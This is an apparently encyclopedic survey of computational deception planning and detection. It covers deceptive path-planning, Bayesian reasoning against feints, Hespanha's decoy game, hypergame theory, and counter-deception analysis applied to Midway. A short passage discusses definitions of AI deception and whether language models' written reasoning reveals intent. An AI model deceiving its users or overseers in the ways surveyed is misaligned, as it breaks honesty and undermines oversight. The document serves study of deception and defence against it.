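# Detecting and planning deception by computer against a reasoning opponent

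## What it means to detect and to plan deception by computer

Deception planning is the automated choice of actions partly for the false or uncertain beliefs they will cause in an opponent. Deception discovery is the automated inference, from evidence, that an opponent is hiding something or sending false signals, and of what the truth is. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. A hostile controller watches the convoy and will send an assassin once she knows where it is going. She is the observer, the party who watches another's behaviour and infers its goals, state or role. A program that chooses the convoy's route to keep her from learning the destination for as long as possible is planning deception. A program on her side that uses the convoy's turns to infer whether it is faking and where it is really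 headed is doing deception discovery.

Detecting and planning deception are both part of "adversarial reasoning", which Kott and Ownby (2015) define in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* as computing an adversary's states, intentions and actions while trying to counter them. They list deception discovery and deception planning alongside plan recognition (working out what an opponent is trying to do from what it has done so far) and strategy generation. They illustrate the need to include deception with CADET, a planning program for US Army ground operations that expanded a commander's sketch into a detailed battle plan. Nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs without knowing which were which, and gave CADET an average of 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4, but CADET did not reason about concealment or deception. The RAID program, which came next, searched for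 feints and hidden forces, and Kott and McEneaney's book *Adversarial Reasoning* has chapters on detecting deception, on its value and on robustness against it.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

The military strategists Whaley (1982) and Bell (2003) divided deception into two methods, and most computer scientists in the field have kept this distinction. Dissimulation, also called concealment or denial, hides the real so that the opponent cannot tell what is true. Simulation shows the false, as a feint or a decoy does, so that the opponent believes something untrue. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) adds that Bell and Whaley saw three variations on each method and expected a deceiver to combine them.

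Masters and Sardina use probabilities to define the distinction between simulation and dissimulation. At every point on the route, the observer gives each destination a probability. The convoy dissimulates wherever the real destination is no more probable than some other one, and it simulates wherever a false destination is more probable than the real one. Simulation is therefore a special case of dissimulation. If the convoy simulates well, the assassin goes to the wrong town, whereas if it only dissimulates, the controller has to guess and may guess right.

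The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) divides deception differently, separating deception that increases the enemy's ambiguity from deception that decreases it and leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". The second kind reinforces what the commander already believes, and it is harder to plan because it requires comprehensive information on the enemy's processes and intelligence systems. The two divisions do not match exactly, because a force can increase ambiguity by showing many false things at once.

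Deception is also easy to confuse with secrecy and sensor error. Secrecy keeps evidence from the observer; if the convoy travels unseen, the controller learns nothing and knows it. Deception mostly works through evidence that does reach her. The distinction is not sharp, though, and *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) allows silence to count as deceptive when the sender could have brought the audience closer to the truth by speaking. Sensor error misleads without any sender, which makes it good cover for deception. According to the US Army, German forces jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere, and in February 1942 three warships escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming.

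The shortest road may serve several destinations equally well, and Masters and Sardina point out that a route can be deceptive by their definition without any detour. This makes honest ambiguity an awkward case, because a driver who takes that road only to save petrol leaves the controller just as uncertain as one who takes it to confuse her.

Many computational accounts define deception by its effect on beliefs and leave out conscious intent, because the deceiver is often a program and it is unclear whether a program intends anything. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call a system deceptive when it "systematically causes others to form false beliefs" to promote some outcome other than seeking the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidents. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *AI Deception*, propose three observable signs that a false signal is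 more than an error: it becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions confirm that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions.

Philosophers who hold that deceiving requires an intention to deceive will find this too broad, and the driver saving petrol is a fair example of why. The dispute hardly matters for a route planner, since anyone can read its objective function and check whether it includes the observer's beliefs. Language models have no such readable objective. Some researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for its intentions, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether that reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

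### How an observer weighs evidence

Goal recognition means computing how probable each possible goal of an agent is, given its observed actions. The arithmetic behind it is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the convoy has only two possible destinations, one north and one south, and the controller initially thinks them equally likely. She believes that 90 per cent of northbound convoys take the north road, as do 10 per cent of southbound ones. If she sees the convoy take that road, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9:1 in favour of north and she is 90 per cent sure of it.

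Now suppose she allows for feints, and believes that 45 per cent of southbound convoys start out on the north road. The same turn now has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds are 2:1 and she is only 67 per cent sure. The hard part of deception discovery is finding the rate at which a deceiver would produce the same evidence, here put at 45 per cent, because an opponent has good reason to hide or change it.

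### Four kinds of opponent

Masters and Sardina plan against a naive observer, who takes behaviour at face value and does not expect deception. Their observer assumes travellers take the shortest route. For each destination, she takes the distance left to travel, subtracts the distance from the start, and favours the destination with the lowest result. A deceiver who knows this formula can work out her beliefs at every point on the map before setting off. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, object that this approach makes the problem a one-sided optimisation and leaves open what the traveller should do without access to the observer's model, or how the observer should interpret a traveller who may be faking.

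The other three kinds are reasoning opponents: they allow for deception in their inferences or adapt to what they have seen.

Suspicion, the correction the controller made when she allowed for feints, can also leave her with less information. If she comes to believe that southbound convoys take the north road 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and seeing a convoy on that road no longer helps her judge where it is heading. Sobel observes that a receiver who ignores every signal cannot be deceived, but such a receiver cannot be informed either. Early in the Second World War, a lost German aircraft carrying real plans for attacking Holland and Belgium made a forced landing in Belgium. The passengers tried but failed to burn the papers. According to the US Army's account, the Belgian authorities took the plans for a deception because they thought the Germans could not be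 so careless.

Game theory can show how much to suspect deception, at least in games small enough to solve. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Rostobaya and colleagues set up a zero-sum game in which an attacker heads for one of two goals, known only to itself, while a defender sends resources to one goal or the other at each step. The defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's goal by Bayes' rule, using as likelihoods the probabilities with which the attacker's strategy picks each path. The equilibrium determines how often the attacker feints, so the defender doesn't have to guess. The attacker mixes shortest and longer paths at random and, given the defender's response,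 can't gain by changing the mix.

An opponent who reasons this well can still end up with a false belief. Even if the controller who expects 45 per cent of southbound convoys to feint has the figure exactly right, she gives the true destination only one chance in three when a southbound convoy takes the north road. Had it taken the south road, she would have given the true destination a chance of about 85 per cent. Sobel's definition compares the belief that a signal causes with the beliefs that other available signals would have caused, so by that test the convoy has deceived her, though her reasoning is faultless. He finds deception typical of mixed-strategy equilibria in zero-sum games where one player has private information and the other sees its moves. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allied feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and allows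 some players to reason less well than others. In some versions of the model, the rational players exploit the limited ones and are not fooled themselves. In others, the equilibrium is mixed and protects every player from exploitation.

The learner does not need to solve a game. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the learner is an observer who predicts the destination from the first part of each trip. She then receives the whole route and the true destination, and adjusts her model before the next trip. A deception that works at first becomes less effective as she learns. A planner that corrects itself after every trip does somewhat better, but each correction responds to her previous model, and the lag builds up.

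A deceiver can also exploit an opponent's ability to learn. Egypt mobilised its reservists twenty-three times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and the US Army uses the case to illustrate how repeated false alarms make an opponent less alert. The British radar operators of 1942 had also learned from experience what the Germans wanted them to learn.

### Changed beliefs, changed actions, changed outcomes

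A deception may change what the opponent believes, what it does, or how the contest ends, and each of these can happen without the next. US Army planners write down the three separately, starting with the last. The deception goal is the advantage the commander wants, such as superior combat power along the main line of attack. The deception objective is what the enemy must do or not do to create that advantage, such as holding its armoured reserve out of reach for the first 36 hours. The desired perception is what the enemy commander must believe to give that order. The Army warns planners that a deception plan must lead the enemy to a decision, not just a belief.

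Planning researchers have often scored a deceiver only on what the observer believes. Rostobaya and colleagues criticise this approach because it ignores how those beliefs affect the observer's actions, and so can't show how much deception is worthwhile. In their own game, the score is the amount of defence at the true goal when the attacker arrives. Suppose the goal is ten minutes away and the defender places one unit of defence a minute. A defender who knows the goal will have ten units waiting. If a detour stretches the trip to 14 minutes and confuses the defender into placing only half the units correctly, the attacker meets seven. A 24-minute detour that causes the same confusion would score just as well on belief, but the attacker would meet twelve units, two more than on the direct route.

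### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Deception discovery needs different measures of success. The hit rate, the share of real deceptions that a detector reports, means little alone, because a detector that always reports deception has a perfect hit rate. A false alarm is a report of deception where there was none. How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of cases that involve deception.

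The National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), worked this out for a screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. If the test is set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. The prior odds of spying are 1:999, and a spy is about five times as likely as a loyal employee to fail (a likelihood ratio of about 5), so the odds after a failed test are about 5:999, or 8:1,598. About one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. A stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 and raises the likelihood ratio to about 51, but 8 of the 10 spies then pass.

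Those figures don't account for spies who try to beat the test. The Council's finding that polygraphs do better than chance covers only people untrained in countermeasures, and it feared that the people who pose the most serious threats would have the motive and resources to learn them. The base rate of deception can also change. An opponent who learns that a detector is weak has reason to deceive more often, and one who knows that it raises many false alarms can set some off on purpose until the other side ignores them.

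## What manipulated observations are worth to a rational attacker

The engineer João Hespanha wanted to know whether deception depends on human weaknesses or whether strictly rational players would deceive each other too. He studied this question with a game about air strikes that is small enough to solve exactly, first with two of his students in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) and later in *Application and Value of Deception*, his chapter of Kott and McEneaney's book.

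An attacker has to strike one of two equally valuable targets, A and B, and a defender has three units to split between them. The attacker loses 0 if the strike meets no units, c1 if it meets one, c2 if it meets two and 1 if it meets all three. Both c1 and c2 lie between 0 and 1, and c1 is no larger than c2. The attacker wants a small loss and the defender wants a large one, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.8.

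### No observations

In the first version, the attacker sees nothing before it strikes. If it always struck the same target, a defender who worked this out would put all three units there, and the strike would cost the attacker 1. The attacker therefore tosses a fair coin to choose its target. Against a coin toss, a defender who puts all three units at one target (a 3-0 layout) imposes an average cost of 0.5, while one who splits them two and one (a 2-1 layout) imposes an average of (c1 + c2)/2, which is 0.6. The defender therefore chooses the 2-1 layout and tosses its own coin to decide which target gets two units.

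Game theorists call the average loss at equilibrium the value of the game, which is 0.6 here. Neither side has to keep its method secret. For example, an attacker who knows that the defender tosses a coin still can't tell which target is weaker.

### Observations that the defender controls

In the second version the defender places its units and may then show one of them. The attacker sees that unit, and nothing else, before choosing a target. Hespanha gives names to the main policies on each side:

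| Side | Policy | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Blind | Strikes the same target whatever it sees |
| Attacker | Naive | Avoids a target where it sees a unit |
| Attacker | Counter-deception | Strikes a target where it sees a unit |
| Defender | No-information | Shows nothing |
| Defender | Disclosure | Shows a unit at the better-defended target |
| Defender | Deception | Shows a unit at the less-defended target |

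Suppose the defender hides two units at A and shows the third at B. A naive attacker avoids B, strikes A and loses 0.8. A counter-deception attacker assumes that the unit at B is a decoy, strikes B and loses 0.4.

The value is still 0.6. The attacker can keep it from going higher by tossing a coin to choose between the two blind policies, and the defender can keep it from going lower by showing nothing. The value is also 0.6 in another equilibrium, where the defender always shows a unit, half the time at each target, and the attacker mixes naive and counter-deception policies equally. The unit that the attacker sees is real and its position is exact, but it is equally likely to be at the stronger or the weaker target, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

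Hespanha and colleagues call it a paradox that deception becomes useless when the defender can manipulate the most, because an intelligent opponent ignores the data. But control over the observations is worth nothing only in comparison with facing an attacker who can see nothing. An attacker who saw every unit would always strike the weaker target, so the defender could do no better than a 2-1 layout and a cost of 0.4. Compared with that, control over the observations is worth 0.2 to the defender.

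The choice of baseline also matters when reading newer results. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) includes a game on a four-by-four grid in which only the defender knows which of two assets is real, and the attacker has to infer it from where the defender sends resources. At equilibrium the defender sends some resources to the decoy and scores −16.68, compared with −20.6 when the attacker knows the real asset from the start. The 19 per cent improvement is relative to the score against a fully informed attacker, so it doesn't conflict with Hespanha's result.

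### Imperfect sensors

In practice, a defender shows a unit by leaving it without camouflage, and the attacker looks for it with sensors that may miss a shown unit or detect a hidden one. In the third version, each target has a probability of triggering a detection, which depends on how many units are there and whether one is in the open. If both targets trigger a detection, the attacker acts as if neither had.

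Hespanha calls sensors trustworthy if two hidden units are at least as likely to set off a detection as one shown unit. Suppose the chance is 0.7 for two hidden units, 0.5 for one shown and 0.9 for three hidden. The defender's best policy is to hide two units at one target and show the lone unit at the other every time. The attacker knows this and still does best with naive policies. If the two hidden units are at A, one of three things happens:

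- Only A sets off a detection (probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The attacker strikes B and pays 0.4.
- Only B sets off a detection (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The attacker strikes A and pays 0.8.
- Both do, or neither does (0.5). The attacker tosses a coin and pays 0.6 on average.

The average cost is 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.56, so the sensors reduce the attacker's cost by 0.04. "Naive" is a misleading name for this attacker, who has allowed for the decoy. A detection at A alone is still more than twice as likely if A is the stronger target, so applying Bayes' rule also leads to striking B. The decoy still helps the defender. If the defender hid the lone unit as well, cutting the chance of a detection there from 0.5 to 0.2, the sensors would distinguish the two targets better and the attacker's cost would fall to 0.50. Massing all three units would be far worse for the defender, because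 the attacker would usually detect them and strike the empty target.

Now suppose the chance of a detection is 0.3 for two hidden units, 0.9 for one shown unit and 0.1 for one hidden unit. These sensors are untrustworthy, since they mostly pick up what the defender chooses to show. The average cost to the attacker then depends on how often the defender, using a 2-1 layout, shows the lone unit:

| Defender shows the lone unit | Naive attacker | Blind attacker | Counter-deception attacker |
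|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If the defender never shows the decoy, the attacker's sensors are slightly informative. Always showing it works very well against a naive attacker but badly against one who expects it. If the defender shows it a quarter of the time, the weaker target sets off a detection with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, as often as the stronger one. A detection at A alone is then equally likely whether A is strong or weak, so the attacker does no better by following the sensors, or by doing the opposite, than by ignoring them. The value returns to 0.6.

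The decoy here achieves dissimulation (hiding the truth) but not simulation (showing something false). The attacker considers each target equally likely to be the weaker one both before and after it looks, so it never forms a false belief about which to strike.

Hespanha and colleagues expected untrustworthy sensors to be common. In their simplest model, the attacker spots each shown unit with probability p and each hidden unit with probability q, independently, and its sensors are trustworthy only if p is at most 2q − q². If the attacker spots a hidden unit 30 per cent of the time, its sensors become untrustworthy once it spots a shown unit more than 51 per cent of the time. Sensors are untrustworthy in two-thirds of the range where p is at least q, but this is weak evidence about practice because real sensors need not be spread evenly across that range.

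### When the decoy layout defends badly

So far the decoy has not weakened the defence, because a 2-1 layout was the best one anyway. If c1 + c2 is below 1, the defender would rather mass its units. Massing them leaves no lone unit to use as a decoy, so the defender has to weaken its defence to deceive.

Take c1 = 0.2 and c2 = 0.6, with the same untrustworthy sensors and a 0.5 chance of detecting three hidden units. Without sensors, the defender would hide all three units together and the value would be 0.5. With sensors, a naive attacker would bring the value down to 0.25 if the defender did this every time. If the defender used the decoy every time, an attacker who tossed a coin would bring the value down to 0.4. At equilibrium, the defender uses the decoy in about 68 per cent of games and hides all three units together in the rest, for a value of 0.43.

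Hespanha explains that the defender limits its use of deception here because the 2-1 layout protects the targets poorly. This doesn't always make decoys rare. The 68 per cent here is well above the quarter in the earlier example, and the share depends on the sensors and on the gap between c1 and c2. The defender can no longer cancel out the sensors without loss, and the drop from 0.5 to 0.43 comes from the weaker layout. The attacker follows its sensors in about 27 per cent of games and otherwise tosses a coin. If it always tossed a coin, the defender would go back to massing its units.

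With trustworthy sensors, the defender may give up deception altogether. Suppose c1 = 0.1 and c2 = 0.3, and the chance of a detection is 0.35 for two hidden units, 0.3 for one shown and 0.4 for three hidden. The defender then masses and hides its units every time and gets a value of 0.3, compared with less than 0.2 if it used the decoy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The zero-sum assumption rules out any common interest. A defender who would rather prevent the raid than inflict losses on the attacker might gain by honestly showing its strength, and the attacker might gain by believing it. Zero-sum games may also be unusually favourable to deceivers. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) reports that, in games with random payoffs, a player gained substantially more by misleading a learning opponent when the game was zero-sum than when the players' interests were partly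 shared. In the partly shared games, the gains were consistently low. However, the opponent was a deterministic learner, which made it easier to exploit than an equilibrium player. Games in which one side commits to a policy first and announces it need a different analysis, because the obvious way to deceive is to announce a false policy.

Both players also know the costs c1 and c2, but the attacker mostly doesn't need them. It tosses a coin if it has no sensors or untrustworthy ones, and follows its sensors if they are trustworthy. It needs the exact costs only when its sensors are untrustworthy and c1 + c2 is below 1. The attacker can manage with so little information because the targets are equally valuable. If A were worth more than B, the attacker would have to know by how much to set its odds, and the defender could exploit a mistake. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum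 Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) studies a deceiver who can alter the payoffs that its victim sees, within a limit. The deceiver chooses the alteration and its own action together to gain the most from the victim's best response to the false payoffs. The victim is a naive opponent because it doesn't suspect the alteration.

Sensor quality matters more to the attacker. If it wrongly trusts the sensors that detect a shown unit 90 per cent of the time, a defender who realises this will show the decoy in every game and raise the cost to 0.72, which is worse for the attacker than having no sensors. If it instead ignores the trustworthy sensors that brought the cost down to 0.56, the cost rises by only 0.04. On these figures, an attacker unsure about its sensors has good reason to lean towards ignoring them.

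The defender also needs to know how well the attacker's sensors work, but a wrong estimate may do little harm. Suppose the defender shows the decoy a quarter of the time because it thinks the sensors detect a shown unit 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Even an attacker who knows the true figure can reduce the loss only from 0.60 to 0.58.

### Deception through limited look-ahead

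Hespanha's players also have unlimited computing power. The air-strike game takes little computation to solve, since the attacker has only eight fixed policies and the defender ten. But a general method for games with hidden information takes exponentially longer as the game grows. If one player can calculate further than the other, it can deceive even in a game where both see everything.

Hespanha describes a player who can work through every possible continuation and an opponent who can look only N steps ahead. The stronger player can invite a reply that looks good for N steps but proves damaging later. In chess, the player might offer a pawn that seems safe to take because the damage comes one move beyond the opponent's search. Human players often exploited early chess programs this way, until faster computers and better evaluation of positions ended this advantage.

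A program that can examine only a limited number of positions has to choose which lines of play to search deeply. Its opponent can create diversions that draw the search away from the line the opponent intends to follow. Hespanha treats limited attention span as the human counterpart of this limit, and argues that military deceivers gain most when they exploit it together with limited information. His example is the Allied feint at Calais, which led Hitler to hold back divisions from Normandy because he expected the main assault to come later.

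*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) applies the idea to an opponent who can't watch everything. In one test, a defender moves along the top row of a grid and can use either a row sensor or a column sensor to locate the other player, but not both at once. The other player delays its sideways moves until the defender has little time to respond. By then the column sensor is usually right, but its readings don't improve the defender's beliefs because the defender interprets them with a wrong model of how the other player behaves, which better sensors alone wouldn't correct.

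### Players with different pictures of the game

Hypergame theory, which Bennett introduced in 1977, lets each player have its own picture of the game. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) lists the ways a player can be wrong: it may misjudge what the others want or what they can do, or not know that some of them are playing. In a first-level hypergame, the players have different pictures and none of them knows it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the pictures differ. In a third-level hypergame, at least one player knows that another player knows this.

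A small example comes from the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Dando analysed in 1979. Trencsenyi reconstructs the example in *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) with the ranks below. The first number in each cell is Germany's rank for the outcome and the second is France's, and higher is better.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
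|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French high command dismissed an attack through the Ardennes because of the terrain, so it considered only the first two rows and columns of the table. In that smaller game, Germany does better in the north whatever France does, and France's best reply is to reinforce the north, which gives it 2 instead of 1. This reasoning is sound for the smaller game, but Germany also saw the third row, the Ardennes attack, and expected France to go north. If France does so, attacking through the Ardennes gives Germany 5, compared with 3 for attacking in the north, and leaves France with 0. Had both sides seen the whole table, they could have settled on a German attack in the north with France ready to counter-attack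 in the Ardennes, which ranks 3 for Germany and 2 for France.

Trencsenyi calls the historical outcome a weak hypergame equilibrium, meaning that each side's move belongs to an equilibrium of the game it thinks it is playing. A strong equilibrium would require the whole outcome to be an equilibrium of both games, which is impossible here because the game the French thought they were playing did not include an attack through the Ardennes.

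The main alternative is a Bayesian game, in which each player assigns probabilities to what the others want and can do. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) reports Bennett's objection that real players don't think in such distributions. The two approaches also differ in how evidence can change a player's beliefs. A French planner who gave the Ardennes attack a small probability could raise that probability as reports came in, but one who had left the attack out altogether would have no probability to update.

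France was surprised more than deceived, since its own planners had ruled out the Ardennes. Brumley contrasts this with the Normandy landings, where each side knew the other's options and the Allies manipulated Germany's beliefs about Allied preferences. Germany thought it had deceived the Allies into believing that it was defending Normandy, and that they would therefore land at Calais. The Allies expected Germany to defend Calais and landed in Normandy. Analysing this third-level hypergame takes eight separate games, because with two players the number doubles at each level.

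Analysts usually draw up these pictures after the event, when it is easy to choose ones that fit. Trencsenyi's program takes an outcome and searches for beliefs that would make it rational. With the French picture and all the ranks fixed in advance, it found only one German picture that explained the Ardennes attack, in which Germany was certain that France would go north, as it might have been if it had intelligence of the French plan. For the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the program found 16 second-level hypergames that made mutual cooperation rational. Knowing what the players did may therefore not be enough to work out who misunderstood what.

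A player in the middle of a contest needs a way to act on its picture without trusting it completely. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, describe a formula by Vane for this purpose. It includes a number g, the "fear of being outguessed", and gives a plan the score

(1 − g) × (expected result if the player's beliefs are right) + g × (worst expected result)

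The formula applies to the air-strike attacker with untrustworthy sensors. Suppose the attacker believes that the defender shows a decoy in every game. A counter-deception policy would then give the attacker a loss of 0.48, compared with 0.6 for a coin toss. But a defender who expected this policy could mass all three units at one target and show one of them, which would raise the attacker's loss to at least 0.95. The coin toss is therefore the better plan once the attacker puts its chance of being outguessed above about one in four. Kovach and colleagues describe the same general pattern, in which a player does better to exploit a supposed weakness when its fear of being outguessed is low and to switch to equilibrium play as that fear rises.

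Trencsenyi and colleagues had found 380 publications by April 2026 and counted 49 that use hypergames to support an agent's own decisions. Cybersecurity is the most active field, and practical systems often simplify the nested beliefs. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024), for instance, concerns when a defender should reveal hidden sensors to an attacker who is trying to jam its network.

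A misperception may not last when a game is repeated. Kovach and colleagues cite a result by Gharesifard and Cortés that rational players who can observe past outcomes perfectly will converge to an equilibrium. However, some of these equilibria are "inconsistent", meaning that at least one player expects the other to move away, but the other never does. Players can escape by trying exploratory actions that reduce the misperception, but if both explore, play may end in a cycle.

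## Testing evidence for deception at the Battle of Midway

Unlike the French planners of 1940, who never considered the Ardennes attack, Japanese planners in 1942 did consider the move that defeated them. In war games before the Battle of Midway, they raised the possibility that American aircraft carriers would appear on their fleet's flank, but the umpire prevented any serious planning for it. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) presents a partly automated method for detecting deception and applies it to the intelligence that Japan had at the time.

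Stech and Elsässer begin with four errors that make people easy to deceive, taken from research on how auditors and others detect fraud. The errors form a rough sequence. Analysts overlook an anomaly or dismiss it as irrelevant. If they notice it, they blame a gap in collection or a processing error. If they look further, they still don't recognise it as a sign of deception. If they do suspect deception, they don't connect it to the opponent's strategic goals or test a complete deceptive plan against all the evidence. Stech and Elsässer attribute these errors to habits of reasoning that work well for common events but badly for rare ones such as deception.

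### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Their starting point is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA in the 1970s. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence and assumptions for and against each.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
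4. Refine the matrix and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

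The matrix is meant to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits, since the same evidence often fits several. But Stech and Elsässer worry that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. Analysts who ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence tend to neglect how likely it was beforehand, and how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false.

Their example is the detection of krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst may conclude that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton usually comes from reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose one such country in ten enriches uranium, and sensors detect krypton in 90 per cent of those countries and 5 per cent of the others.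 The likelihood ratio is then 18, and detecting krypton raises the odds of enrichment from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 per cent. If pipelines are common and sensors detect krypton in 50 per cent of the other countries, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8 and the probability is about 17 per cent.

A country without a programme could exploit the difference by releasing krypton deliberately, as a cheap way to deter its neighbours. Suppose that 40 per cent of countries without a programme would bluff in this way, and that pipelines would set off a detection in 5 per cent of the rest. Sensors would then detect krypton in 43 per cent of countries without a programme, and the probability of enrichment after a detection would be only 19 per cent. An analyst who allowed for pipelines but not for bluffs would put that probability at 67 per cent.

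Concealment changes the other half of the ratio. Without bluffs, finding no krypton should lower the probability of enrichment from 10 to about 1 per cent. But if a country with a programme can capture enough of the gas to cut the chance of detection from 90 to 10 per cent, finding none lowers the probability only to 9.5 per cent.

Heuer's fourth step partly meets this objection. If "pipelines but no enrichment" is one of the hypotheses, krypton is consistent with both columns and the analyst gives it little weight. But the analyst has to think of that hypothesis first, and marking krypton "consistent" doesn't show whether it is found in 50 per cent of such countries or 90.

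Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, accept the krypton argument and see another danger in the fourth step. A deceiver concentrates on strong indicators, so the weak evidence an analyst discards may be the only evidence the deceiver has not manipulated. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first and a faked report favours the false one by 9:1. Four minor details, each only 0.6 times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one, would together reduce those odds to about 1.2:1 if they were independent. An analyst who had discarded them would still give the false hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent.

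Stech and Elsässer make two changes to ACH and call the result ACH-CD, for "counter-deception". The list of hypotheses must include plans that involve hiding or faking, and the analyst estimates the probability of each piece of evidence both if a hypothesis is true and if it is false.

### What to look for and what to hide

For battlefield problems, a program does part of this work. The analyst states one or more goals the opponent may have, and the program generates courses of action that would achieve them. It then converts these plans into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It computes the log-likelihood ratio for every state in the network and orders the results by when an observer could first see each state. For strategic questions, such as whether Iran has a nuclear weapons programme, analysts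 supply the hypotheses, evidence and probabilities themselves. The software adds a hypothesis called "Other" so the list covers every possibility.

Logarithms make the evidence easy to compare, because a worthless observation scores zero and the scores of independent observations can be added. With natural logarithms, krypton scores 2.9 if it otherwise appears 5 per cent of the time and 0.6 if it otherwise appears 50 per cent of the time. Finding no krypton scores −2.3 in the 5 per cent case. Stech and Elsässer stress that the absence of evidence often ranks high, and that people are particularly bad at reasoning about it.

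Both sides can use the same ranking. The detector can use high scores to decide where to point its sensors. An opponent who is carrying out the plan can use them to decide what to hide or explain away, and one who is not carrying it out can use them to decide what to fake. Observations that score near zero are not worth either side's effort, and an analyst who knows which they are is less likely to count them as support for a favourite theory.

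This symmetry is a problem for the detector because a competent deceiver will already have hidden or faked the observations at the top of the list. Their true likelihood ratios are therefore lower than the program computes, unless the plans it considers include that deception. In Hespanha's air-strike game, the defender could show a decoy just often enough to bring the ratio down to 1. Evidence keeps its value against a reasoning opponent when hiding or faking it would take a lot of resources.

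### Local and global deception

A satellite image may show nothing because of fog, or because the enemy has made smoke. A paid agent may invent a report to earn more money, or because he is a double agent. Stech and Elsässer call the fog and the greedy agent local, since the problem lies between one event and one observer. They call the smoke and the double agent global, because they are part of an opponent's coordinated plan. A single image or report may look the same whether the cause is local or global.

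Deception becomes easier to distinguish from local faults over many observations, because faults are unlikely to form a consistent pattern across times, events and sensors, whereas a coordinated deception must. Consistency can therefore be a warning, although true reports also agree with one another. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, advised analysts to compare both the average and the spread of suspicious data with those of normal data, because faked data may vary too little. He also recommended checking an anomaly through several kinds of intelligence. Ten radio reports controlled by one deceiver amount to one piece of evidence, so an analyst who multiplies their ten likelihood ratios will be far too confident.

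Jones's third suggestion was to provoke the enemy into revealing more. The Americans did this before Midway. Their codebreakers suspected that "AF", the target named in Japanese messages, was Midway Island, so the island's defenders reported by uncoded radio that they were short of water. Japanese listeners then told Tokyo that AF was short of water.

### What the Japanese navy knew

Japan planned to capture Midway, in the central Pacific, and destroy the rest of the US Pacific Fleet. By the end of May 1942, American intelligence had reconstructed about 90 per cent of the plan. The US fleet prepared an ambush while false radio traffic made its carriers appear to be in the Southwest Pacific.

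Stech and Elsässer compare three hypotheses, all of which Japanese officers had raised before the battle. The Japanese plan relied on the first, that Japan would surprise the Americans, who would then send their carriers to retake Midway. The second was that Japan would surprise the Americans and they would not respond. The third was that the American carriers would already be waiting near Midway. The officers discussed the hypotheses one at a time and never compared all three against all the evidence.

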